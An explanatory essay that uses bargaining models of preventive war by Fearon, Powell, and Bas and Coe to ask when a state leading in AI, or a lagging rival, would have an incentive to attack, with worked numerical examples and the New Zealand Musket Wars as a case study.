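# Preventive war and the spread of a leader's AI: what commitment-problem models show

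## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to lose power relative to a rival and would rather fight before the loss than after it. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up this logic as "better now than later" and writes that historians have traced the motive in wars over nearly three millennia. According to Levy, a declining state fears that it will have less influence in negotiations, that the stronger rival will keep raising its demands, and that war may come anyway on worse terms.

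Much of the theory now uses bargaining models, small mathematical games in which two states divide something both want and either can go to war instead. Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) models the spread of new weapons this way, with firearms and the atomic bomb as cases. One side gets the weapon, the other may copy it, and whichever side expects to lose by the change may fight to prevent it. AI could spread from a leading country to its rivals in a similar way, and the same models can help work out who would have a reason to attack, and when.

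### The bargaining range

Both sides know before a war starts that it will be destructive. The central puzzle in political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why two states that can roughly foresee how a war would end don't agree on something close to that outcome and avoid the destruction. He gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can fight for the whole sum at even odds, but fighting costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

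The general version has two states, A and B, and a stake of size 1, which might be territory or influence over a region. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability p, and B wins it otherwise. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the stake, so on average A gets p − cA from war and B gets 1 − p − cB. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A gets less than p + cB. So both states prefer a deal to war whenever A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

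If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. An even split gives each side 0.5, which is 0.1 more than fighting. If A is much stronger and p = 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.8 and 1.0 but stays just as wide. B gets a far worse deal, but there are still deals both sides prefer to war. In this model, an imbalance of power doesn't explain war, however large it is.

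Fearon's argument that both states would prefer some peaceful settlement to war needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that state A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither state likes gambling for its own sake. Third, the states can divide the stake finely enough to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. The model also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, which leaves out leaders who misjudge badly or who benefit from a war while their citizens bear the losses. Fearon considers such wars important but deliberately sets them aside.

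The cost terms measure the damage of war relative to what the winner gains, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs in the model even if they expect few casualties. The same destruction might count as 0.5 in a quarrel over a border district and 0.1 in a quarrel over which state will dominate the next century. People who think advanced AI will decide which state dominates are in effect assuming that c is small.

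### Why states fight anyway

Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. A state knows things about its forces and its resolve that its rival doesn't, and it has reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, many Russians had contempt for Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

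An indivisible stake is another possible explanation for war, but Fearon finds it less compelling. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, but states can usually add money, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem. Drawing lots with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the losses of fighting, but the loser of the draw may then fight anyway.

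The remaining explanation is the commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will have reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now to keep it. This can happen even if neither side bluffs or makes a mistake.

Suppose one state, the leader, has a new military technology that its rival, the laggard, lacks. If they fought this year, the leader would win with probability 0.9. Both states know that the laggard will have the technology from next year on, and that each side would then win with probability 0.5. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, and the winner would keep the whole stake permanently.

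If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.8 of the stake each year, starting this year. If it keeps the peace, the laggard can offer it at most the whole stake, 1.0, this year. From next year the laggard could get 0.4 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and the leader will get at most 0.6. Compared with fighting, peace gives the leader at most 0.2 more this year and at least 0.2 less in each later year, so by the third year its total is lower than if it had fought.

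Some deals would still be better for both sides than war. If the leader took 0.9 every year forever, it would get more than the 0.8 it expects from war, and the laggard would get 0.1 a year instead of the nothing it would get on average from a war now. The laggard would gladly sign. But the leader knows that the laggard will be able to get at least 0.4 next year, and that no court exists to enforce the deal.

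In Fearon's account, the leader can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rival's good intentions don't solve this problem, since both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and the incentive to renegotiate comes from the new balance of power.

Fearon's example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, that it would not push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger the empire. Such a promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon doesn't claim that this problem caused the First World War on its own. He thinks German leaders hoped at first that Russia would give way, and that their fear of its growth made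 them much more willing to risk war. Levy judges them more harshly. He thinks they wanted the war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Even so, he says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

Within the model, the rising state has one way to avoid war, which is to hand over some of the sources of its future strength. Under the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Bas and Coe doubt that this works for a technology big enough to cause a war, because the side about to gain it would have to give up so much beforehand that it would risk its own survival.

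### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a future loss of relative power, while a pre-emptive attack aims to gain the advantage of striking first when the attacker thinks an enemy strike is imminent. Levy adds that pre-emptors don't want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

Pre-emption has its own commitment problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the bargaining model, the same problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1, as before. A will hold back only if peace gives it at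 least 0.55, and B will hold back only if A gets no more than 0.45, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.3, is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, here 0.2.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds none of them reasoning like the gunslingers in his example, and they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and so makes other causes of war more dangerous. Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power that no agreement can undo is the mechanism behind both preemptive and preventive attacks.

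Pre-emptive and preventive attacks differ in what would remove the motive. A state can weaken the case for pre-emption by dispersing and protecting its forces so that a rival gains little by surprise. The motive for prevention remains if the rival is expected to be stronger in five years. An attack on a data centre to keep a rival from training a better model next year is preventive, even if the attacker calls it pre-emptive.

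### How a technology spreads

In Bas and Coe's model, A's probability of winning is p10 when only A has the technology, p11 when both sides have it, and p00 when neither does. The values below are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and nobody has estimated them for AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| p10 | A's chance of victory when only A has the technology | 0.9 |
| p11 | A's chance of victory when both have it | 0.5 |
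| p00 | A's chance of victory when neither has it | 0.5 |
| cA, cB | cost of war to each side, per period | 0.1 |
| δ | worth today of a payoff of 1 one period later (the discount factor) | 0.9 |
| λ | probability that the laggard acquires the technology in a given period | varies |

The power shift is the change in a side's chance of victory when the technology spreads, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, holding the whole stake forever is worth 10 today, and most of that value comes from future periods.

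Diffusion means that the laggard acquires the technology by any route, including its own research, and λ is the diffusion rate. The average wait is 1/λ periods, which is ten periods if λ is 0.1 and two if λ is 0.5. Leakage is the part of diffusion that the leader didn't choose, such as the theft of designs. Bas and Coe assume that the laggard's chance of acquiring the technology is at least as high after the leader has it as before, since the laggard then knows that it can be built and has something to steal.

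Levy's list of what strengthens the preventive motive fits this notation fairly well. It includes larger shifts and permanent ones. He reports that Britain expected Germany's gains in the mid-1930s to be temporary, and that this expectation was critical to its choice of appeasement. He writes that speed might matter too, because a declining state facing a fast shift has less time to arm, find allies or settle. He also singles out technologies that shift power in a single step, especially nuclear weapons.

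Some parts of a lead in AI spread more easily than others. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Computing power is much harder to steal. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes shortages of AI chips and the memory they need, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. A thief would get today's model without the means to train the next one. *Against racing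 to AGI* (2025) concludes that a huge lead is unlikely if states can steal weights and are skilled enough to use and improve the stolen model. So the diffusion rate could be high for weights but low for the military power that comes with them.

### Two possible attackers

A leader may attack to defend its lead if its chance of winning a war is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.5 when the laggard catches up. A laggard may attack earlier, before the leader has the technology, because its chance of winning is still 0.5 and will drop to 0.1 if it waits. Bas and Coe also find that war can break out while neither side has the technology. *Against racing to AGI* describes the laggard's motive. It expects states in a race to consider both sabotage and physical strikes because they fear subservience to an opponent with far stronger AI. This fear is greatest if the lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage,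 one so large that its holder could impose its wishes on rivals and keep that position.

Faster diffusion can give the leader a reason to attack and take one away from the laggard. The leader's lead ends sooner, so it has a reason to fight while the lead lasts. The laggard's period of weakness is shorter, and so easier to wait out. It lasts two periods on average if λ is 0.5 and twenty if λ is 0.05. But if fast diffusion would make the leader attack as soon as it has the technology, a laggard that expects this has a reason to attack first.

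## One foreseen shift in power: Fearon and Powell

Fearon's model of preventive war takes the simplest case, in which both states know that the laggard will catch up and when. The states divide a stake in each of infinitely many periods. In every period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides how to divide the stake from then on. The rising state's chance of winning jumps once, between the first and second periods, then stays constant.

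As before, some fixed division would leave both states better off than fighting, but the rising state cannot promise to keep to it after its power jumps.

### Working backwards from the shift

The model is easiest to solve by working backward. In this example, the leader's chance of winning a war falls from 0.9 this year to 0.5 next year. Each state in Fearon's model bears the cost of war once, so the running cost of 0.1 a year must be converted to a present value, which is 1 with a discount factor of 0.9.

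After the shift, the leader could get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year by fighting, so the laggard demands 0.6 and the leader accepts the remaining 0.4. This year the laggard is still weak and would give up the whole stake to avoid a war, but one year's stake is worth only 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the leader in total. War now is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the leader attacks.

These totals are easier to compare when converted to constant yearly payoffs of equal value. Multiplying each total by 1 − δ, here 0.1, gives 0.8 for war and 0.46 for peace.

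For the general case, let q1 and q2 be the rising state's chance of winning before and after the shift, and c the declining state's one-off cost of war. The declining state compares two totals:

- war now: (1 − q1)/(1 − δ) − c
- the best possible peace: 1 + δ(1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − δc

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling, war is better when

δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the size of the power shift. In the example, it is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the right side is 0.01. The right side is small because a one-time cost matters little over an infinite horizon.

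In this model the laggard never attacks. After the shift it makes a demand, the leader gives way, and they live in peace. The leader attacks in the first year only because that peace is worth so little to it. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain. A state that leads in AI could likewise have a preventive motive without believing that its rival would ever use AI to attack it.

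Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If the leader could bind itself now to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the laggard would gain nothing by pressing for them, and the leader would have no reason to fight this year. But next year the leader will have no reason to fight for 0.4 when it can get 0.4 without a war, and both sides know this.

### Powell's condition

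In Fearon's game the rising state makes all the demands, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A leader that bargained better might get more than 0.46 from peace. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, works out the most that a declining state could get from peace. If war would give it more than that, the states will fight however well they bargain. He counts the costs of war per period, as the running example does.

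Let p1 and p2 be the leader's chance of winning before and after the shift. By fighting now, the leader gets p1 − cA a year. From next year the laggard can get 1 − p2 − cB by fighting and will accept nothing less, so the leader can get at most p2 + cB. This year it can get at most the whole stake, 1. In steady payoffs, this year has a weight of 1 − δ and all later years together have a weight of δ. So the leader attacks if

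p1 − cA > (1 − δ) + δ(p2 + cB).

With the running numbers, war gives the leader 0.8 and peace gives it at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The leader therefore attacks even if the laggard offers the best terms it credibly can.

By the same formula and with these costs, the leader is certain to attack if its chance of winning drops by more than about 0.22 in one year. For very patient states the threshold falls to 0.2, the two sides' combined cost of war per year. Powell later used a version in which war destroys a fraction d of the stake. The threshold for patient states is then d/(1 − d), or 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the stake.

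Powell's general condition depends on the payoff each side can "lock in", meaning secure on its own by fighting. The leader can lock in 8 now. The laggard can lock in 4 next year, which is worth 3.6 today. These add up to 11.6, but holding the whole stake forever is worth only 10, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

Powell finds the same pattern beyond wars between states, in models of coups, civil wars and even legislation. In a model of civil war by Fearon, a government that is briefly weak would like to offer rebels lasting control of their region. The rebels expect it to take the region back once it recovers, so they fight while it is weak. In each case, the weak side would need several periods to concede enough to satisfy the strong side, but it won't be weak for that long.

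Repeated dealings between states don't help either. In many games, patient players keep a bargain because breaking it would lose them future cooperation. Powell shows that his condition can never hold in a game that repeats without change. The shift in power makes the threat of future punishment too weak to enforce a bargain.

### The same fall in smaller steps

Suppose the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in four yearly steps of 0.1. For the first step, Powell's formula gives 0.8 for war and at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for peace, so it doesn't predict war.

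Spreading the fall over four years doesn't guarantee peace either. The formula gives a sufficient condition for war, and 0.91 is far too generous in this case because it assumes that the leader could go on getting 0.9 a year while its power was still falling. The lock-in sum can cover the whole fall instead. The leader can lock in 8 now, and the laggard can lock in 4 in four years, which is worth about 2.6 today. The total is 10.6, still more than 10. Even if the laggard gave up the whole stake in each of the four years, peace would be worth only 7.4 to the leader, less than the 8 it can lock in now. The leader therefore attacks at once, as it would if the fall came in a single step.

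A slower fall makes peace possible. The table shows the leader's steady payoff from peace when the same fall of 0.4 is spread over more years in equal steps. In the middle column, the leader gets the best terms the laggard could credibly offer. In the right-hand column, the laggard gives up the whole stake in the first year but keeps all the savings from peace after that, as in Fearon's game. War is worth 0.8 throughout.

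| Years until the fall is complete | Peace, best terms for the leader | Peace, best later terms for the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Peace becomes possible if the fall takes seven years with the best terms for the leader, or 18 years with the best terms for the laggard. The size of the fall also matters. In Powell's calculation, a fall smaller than the combined cost of war, here 0.2, would not force the states into war at any speed.

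The seven-year figure follows from the discount factor. With these numbers, peace requires the fall to take long enough that a payoff at the end of it is worth only half as much as the same payoff today. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, that takes about six and a half years. If leaders valued next year's payoffs at half of this year's, it would take about one year.

When the technology moves in months, a period could be a month instead of a year, but more frequent talks don't help if the laggard can hand over too little before the shift is complete. A fall of 0.4 over a year is only about 0.03 a month, but the monthly discount factor is about 0.99, and the whole stake for one month is worth much less than the whole stake for a year. Over the year, the laggard can still hand over at most one year's worth of the stake, so the leader's best peace is still worth 0.64, and war is still worth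 0.8.

If both sides were sure that a laggard would match the leader's military use of AI within months, the shift in power would be far too fast for this kind of peace. The speed of the shift depends on how quickly the laggard's prospects in a war improve, which may take much longer than copying an AI model.

Powell doubts that ordinary economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause war in this way, though he admits that it's extremely hard to find plausible values for such simple models. His doubt is hard to reconcile with the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim, which Fearon quotes, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Powell is right, either the leaders of the time overestimated how fast their rivals were rising, or they had other reasons to fight as well. A new weapon can change the balance much faster than growth can, so it fits the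 mechanism better.

### What the result assumes

**Both states know when the leader's chance of winning will fall, and by how much.** Bas and Coe criticise earlier models for this assumption, and in their own model the technology spreads at a random time. Nobody can say when a rival will catch up in AI, and a leader might doubt that it will catch up at all. Since the leader compares a war now with an expected loss later, doubt about the loss weakens its reason to attack. But a leader that is wrongly certain of the loss has as strong a reason to attack as one that is right.

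**The rising side cannot pay out of its future gains.** In the one-step example, peace would bring the laggard 3.6 in total, while a war now would bring it nothing on average. The leader needs 8 to stay at peace but can count on at most 6.4. If the laggard could borrow the missing 1.6 against its future share and hand it over this year, both would be better off than at war, and the laggard would still have 2. Payment in advance would solve the commitment problem because the laggard could not take it back. But a lender would have to trust the laggard to repay after it had become stronger, and few assets are large enough to make up for a lasting change in the balance of power.

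The model also keeps the stake the same size every year. If advanced AI makes the stake grow, as many people expect, a peaceful deal will be harder to reach, because even this year's whole stake will do less to compensate a leader for giving up a share of a much larger stake later.

Fearon's and Powell's models assume that the winner of a war takes everything and never has to fight again. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory is an incomplete explanation of war because it doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If the loser recovers, the problem comes back.

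With the running example's numbers, war is worth fighting if victory keeps the laggard down for three years, but not if it does so for only two. For AI, the assumption that victory lasts is probably the weakest of the three. Occupying a country might stop it from building AI for a long time, but destroying its data centres would leave it with its researchers and perhaps copies of its models.

The models also assume that keeping the peace costs states nothing beyond what they concede. Powell shows that the cost of deterrence can cause a war even if power isn't shifting. Suppose each side must spend 0.15 of the stake on arms every year to keep the other from attacking, while a war would destroy 0.2 of it and end the need for arms. If the states are patient, at least one of them then does better by fighting. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring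 the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A leader that expects a permanent and expensive AI arms race after its rival catches up would have this reason to fight in addition to its loss of bargaining power.

### Bargaining over power itself

The main reply to this argument is that states can bargain over the sources of power as well as over what power gets them. Suppose the laggard in the one-step example could stop partway, so that the leader's chance of winning fell only to 0.7. The leader's best peace would then be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, just more than war. The laggard would get 0.2 a year from next year on, which is less than it hoped for but better than the nothing it can expect from a war now. The limit would have to last, because if the leader expected the laggard to resume its rise a year later, the leader would be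 in much the same position as before.

Fearon studied a related problem in 1996, in a model that Powell sets out in detail. Two states bargain over territory, and the more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. Giving up land today therefore makes it harder to refuse a demand tomorrow. Fearon proved that if the chance of winning changes smoothly with territory, the threatened state always gives up land bit by bit rather than fighting at the start. The other state always asks for just enough to leave the threatened state indifferent between giving way and fighting.

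In a simple case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and if they fight, each side loses, once, the value of holding all the land for a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demanding state takes another hundredth of all the land each year. If it starts with half, it has everything after 50 years, without a war. This peace isn't necessarily a good outcome for the state giving way.

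The result fails when the chance of winning jumps. A small piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, may matter so much in a war that a state loses a lot of power at once by giving it up. Powell mentions the Golan Heights before the 1967 war and Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis. Fearon describes Finland's refusal in 1939 to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have contributed to the war.

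The size of jump needed is less clear. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this is partly because a one-time loss from war becomes negligible for very patient states. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the stake, the required size depends on which state has the bargaining power. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a small jump can still lead to war. If its opponent makes them, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the stake. Powell considers jumps that large less plausible for territory.

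For AI, the question is whether states could trade the technology in small enough pieces. Computing power looks fairly divisible. A laggard could accept a limit on its advanced chips or ship some abroad, and the two sides could negotiate the number. Model weights are much less divisible, because a state either has a copy or doesn't, and it can't prove that it has given up every copy. If getting a particular model makes a state's military power jump, the two sides may have no halfway point to agree on.

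Bas and Coe doubt that such deals would work for a technology this important. They assume that the two sides can't monitor each other well enough to enforce a ban on acquiring it. They also argue that transferring resources beforehand only changes the starting balance, so the side that expects to lose from diffusion still expects to lose and will ask for another transfer. After diffusion it can no longer threaten war credibly, so it has to get everything it needs before then. Their argument would be weaker for a limit on chips that the leader could check, because such a limit would reduce the coming shift.

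## The leader's motive when its technology may spread at any time: Bas and Coe

States in Bas and Coe's model know only the odds that the technology will spread, whereas those in Fearon's and Powell's models know when the balance of power will change. The leader therefore has to decide whether to fight to prevent a loss that may still be far off.

### The rules of the game

A has the technology and B doesn't. As before, they divide the stake in every period, but now they take turns proposing a new division. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, go to war, or refuse it peacefully, which leaves the old division in place. A war ends the game on the same terms as in the running example. After each peaceful period, B acquires the technology with probability λ. If it does, A's chance of winning a war permanently falls from p10 to p11.

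In the basic version, λ is constant, so B is no closer to success after ten years of trying than after one. Bas and Coe also study a version in which λ rises as B makes progress, which describes a weapons programme better.

Neither state in the model can influence λ. Bas and Coe defend this assumption for cases in which the technology is worth much more to B than it costs and A cannot enforce a ban. They think both conditions held for the Soviet atomic bomb and for muskets in New Zealand, which Europeans sold for goods that the Māori had in abundance. They also leave out a build-up of ordinary arms, because they think it could make up only for small shifts in power, which don't cause war in the model.

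### Once both sides have the technology

The solution again works backwards from the stage in which both states have the technology. Bas and Coe's Proposition 1 shows that this stage is peaceful. The balance of power can no longer change, so the two states can settle inside the bargaining range, which now runs from p11 − cA to p11 + cB.

In the running example, this range is 0.4 to 0.6. If A's share is within the range, it does not change, because the side that would lose from a change refuses it, and the other side cannot credibly threaten war. If A holds more than 0.6, B can credibly threaten war until A's share falls to 0.6. If A holds less than 0.4, A can credibly threaten war until its share rises to 0.4.

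The text of Proposition 1 in the accepted manuscript has a misprint. When A's share starts too low, it should rise to p11 − cA, as in the proof, but the proposition's text has p10 − cA. With the running numbers, the misprint would give A 0.8 when it could get only 0.4 by fighting.

After diffusion, a leader (A) that had held the whole stake keeps 0.6 a year, which is worth 6 in total. B gets 0.4 a year, the same as it could get by fighting, so A keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a war.

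### The leader's choice

While A alone has the technology, the most that B can offer is the whole stake in every period until it catches up. Call the total value of this to A V. A gets 1 now. In the next period it either drops to the later settlement, with probability λ, or is in the same position as before:

V = 1 + δ[λ(p11 + cB)/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ)V].

Solving for V gives

V = [1 + δλ(p11 + cB)/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − λ)].

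War is worth (p10 − cA)/(1 − δ) to A, or 8 with the running numbers, whatever λ is. If V is less than that, no offer can satisfy A, and A attacks at once.

The harder half of the proof of Proposition 2 shows that the states reach a deal whenever V is at least as large as the value of war. If A got nothing until diffusion, peace would be worth less to A than war. If A got everything, peace would be worth at least as much. The value of peace to A rises smoothly with its share, so some share makes A indifferent between peace and war. Peace destroys nothing, so B gets the rest of the total, which is more than it would get from a war that costs both sides something.

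If λ is 0.05, for example, A would accept 0.89 of the stake each year until B catches up. B would get 0.11 a year until then, but its total would be worth 2, while fighting now would bring it nothing on average.

Bas and Coe let B make the first offer so that A can attack straight away. If A made the first offer, it would have to wait a period before attacking, and B might acquire the technology in that time. They consider this possibility an artefact of taking turns. Such a delay is more realistic when a technology can leak overnight, since it may spread before a leader that needs months to prepare an attack is ready.

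### The threshold

Proposition 2 puts the comparison in one line. War happens if

p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB),

and otherwise there is peace. Moving everything except λ to one side turns this into a threshold for the diffusion rate:

λ > (1 − δ)(1 − p10 + cA) / [δ(p10 − p11 − cA − cB)].

As in Powell's model, the power shift, p10 − p11, must also be larger than the total cost of war, cA + cB, or A won't fight at any diffusion rate.

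With the running numbers, the threshold is (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.11, which is an average wait of nine years. The two 0.2s are the yearly gain and loss from choosing peace over war. As long as the lead lasts, peace can give A the whole stake, which is 0.2 more than the 0.8 it expects from war. After diffusion, peace gives it only 0.6, which is 0.2 less. A is weighing a gain for a few years against an equal yearly loss that starts later but lasts forever. The faster the technology spreads, the sooner the loss starts.

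| Diffusion rate λ | Average wait in years | Value of the best peace to the leader | Value of war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.76 | 8 | peace |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.11 | 8 | peace |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.43 | 8 | war |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.73 | 8 | war |
| 1 | 1 | 6.40 | 8 | war |

Above the threshold, faster diffusion strengthens the leader's motive, but by less and less. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the value of peace by 0.70, while raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers that value by only another 0.33.

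The size of the shift can matter more than its speed. In one of Bas and Coe's examples, λ is 0.25, higher than in the war case above, but the leader's chance of winning falls only from 0.75 to 0.5, so the threshold is 0.78 and the states stay at peace. The threshold is also sensitive to the cost of war. If war cost each side 0.15 a year instead of 0.1, the threshold in the running example would rise from 0.11 to 0.28. At 0.2 each, the shift would only equal the total cost, and the leader would never attack.

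The leader's patience also matters. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.05. The length of a period matters much less, because a shorter period lowers both the threshold and the chance of diffusion in each period. With monthly periods and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is a little under 0.9 per cent a month, or about 10 per cent a year.

The leader acts on the probability of losing its lead, so some wars in this model prevent a loss that would not have come for a long time. At λ = 0.2 the leader always attacks, yet there is about a one-in-ten chance that the laggard would still have lacked the technology ten years later. At λ = 0.05 the leader never attacks, and in one case out of twenty it loses its lead within a year. In Powell's model, wars come just before large, rapid shifts in power, but in Bas and Coe's model wars and such shifts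 are only correlated. Bas and Coe conclude that a historian who looks for preventive motives only where power later shifted will miss some cases.

### Certain diffusion and the division of the savings

When λ = 1, the laggard is sure to catch up next year, as in Fearon's one-step example. Proposition 2 then reduces to Powell's condition, with p10 and p11 as the leader's chances of winning before and after the shift.

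Fearon's condition differs from Powell's in one term. Fearon gives the rising state all the savings from peace, so after the shift the leader gets only p11 − cA. Substituting that for p11 + cB in Powell's condition, and converting Fearon's one-time cost into a yearly one, gives exactly Fearon's condition, δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)². In Bas and Coe's game, the laggard cannot impose a new division. It can only threaten war, and the threat stops working once its share matches what it could win by fighting.

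If diffusion is uncertain, this difference halves the threshold for λ. In Fearon's version, where the laggard takes all the savings from peace, the leader gets 0.4 a year after diffusion instead of 0.6, and it attacks if λ is above about 0.06. It would fight over a loss that was on average as much as 18 years away, compared with nine years in Bas and Coe's version. Fearon's version also doesn't require the shift to exceed the total cost of war. Nobody knows which state would bargain better once both had advanced AI, so a conclusion that holds under only one of these rules is weak.

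### What the rate depends on

In Bas and Coe's model, λ depends on how advanced the laggard's technology is and how good its spies are, but it is fixed, so the leader cannot lower it by protecting its secrets better. A real leader can, and with the running numbers the effect could be large. Suppose the laggard has a 5 per cent chance each year of developing the technology through its own research and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it. Together these make λ about 0.15, and the leader attacks. If the leader could make theft impossible, λ would fall to 0.05 and the leader would have no reason to attack. But if the laggard's own research had a 15 per cent chance of success each year, the leader would attack even if theft were impossible.

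Outsiders can also change the rate. Bas and Coe mention that French help sped up Israel's nuclear programme and that China helped Pakistan. They argue that even opening talks on an arms package can provoke an attack, because the recipient's rival then thinks a shift in power is more likely. They advise a power that wants to change its arms supplies to a client to do so slowly, because the client's rival will give less weight to the part of its loss that comes later. A country that sells advanced AI chips to one of two rivals would be in a similar position.

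### The Musket Wars

Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in New Zealand as their example of a leader attacking. European ships began calling regularly on the northern coast in the early 19th century, and the Māori tribes there obtained muskets before the tribes further south. Fighting between tribes had mostly been local, short and limited to the summer. The northern tribes now raided far to the south and tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had no guns. Bas and Coe say the wars lasted almost 30 years and cite estimates that they cut the Māori population by more than a quarter. NZHistory, a New Zealand government history website, dates the wars more narrowly, from 1818 to the early 1830s, and estimates that they may have killed more than 18,000 people out of a Māori population of perhaps 100,000.

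The shift in power was large and likely to be temporary. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes expected the others to get muskets very soon, because European traders would look for new customers along the coast. War also put little burden on the attackers, because muskets let them kill from a distance and the potato, another European import, gave them food that kept on long marches. Bas and Coe match the case to the parameter values in the running example, where p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5, λ is 0.2 and each side's war cost is 0.1. With these values, λ is well above the threshold. The values are illustrative and were not estimated from New Zealand records.

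The history does show that unusually destructive war accompanied a large advantage that was likely to pass quickly. It is much weaker evidence about why the armed tribes attacked. Bas and Coe cite no source for the claim that the tribes expected to lose their advantage soon, and without that expectation the wars would not be preventive. Raids on unarmed neighbours for land or captives would have looked much the same.

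Historians have also offered other motives. According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, Angela Ballara thinks the wars would have happened even without muskets or contact with Europeans. In her view, war was the last resort for settling disputes in Māori society, and muskets only made it more destructive. NZHistory's *End of the wars* supports her reading by pointing out that the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika wanted *utu*, or redress, for an earlier battle. Bas and Coe take part of their account from Ron Crosby's 1999 history of the wars, which New Zealand Books' review of Ballara's *Taua* calls an uncritical retelling of early European writers.

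Historians dispute even the size of the shift. According to *The Musket Wars*, from the public broadcaster RNZ, Hongi picked up several hundred muskets in Sydney in 1821, and one theory is that his massed volleys made his forces almost unbeatable. Other historians think the guns were too unreliable and inaccurate for that.

The model is also limited by having only two players. Defeating one neighbour did not stop the next tribe along the coast from trading for muskets, and according to NZHistory all the tribes were soon doing so. A leader in AI with several capable rivals would have the same problem, because a war against one would prevent only part of the diffusion the leader feared.

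### When new technologies keep coming

The basic model has a single technology, and once both sides have it the balance of power never changes again. This fits AI poorly, since a laggard that copies this year's model may be behind again next year. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let the balance keep changing. In each period, whichever side the current balance favours, there is a probability λ that a new technology arrives and A's chance of winning jumps to a new value, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each period one side, picked at random, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a refusal means war.

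Either state may now attack. A fights when its chance of winning is unusually high, B fights when A's chance is unusually low, and in between they settle. The equations for the two limits on A's chance have no closed-form solution, so Bas and Coe solved them by computer for many combinations of costs, discount factors and bargaining power. The range in which the states settle shrank as λ rose.

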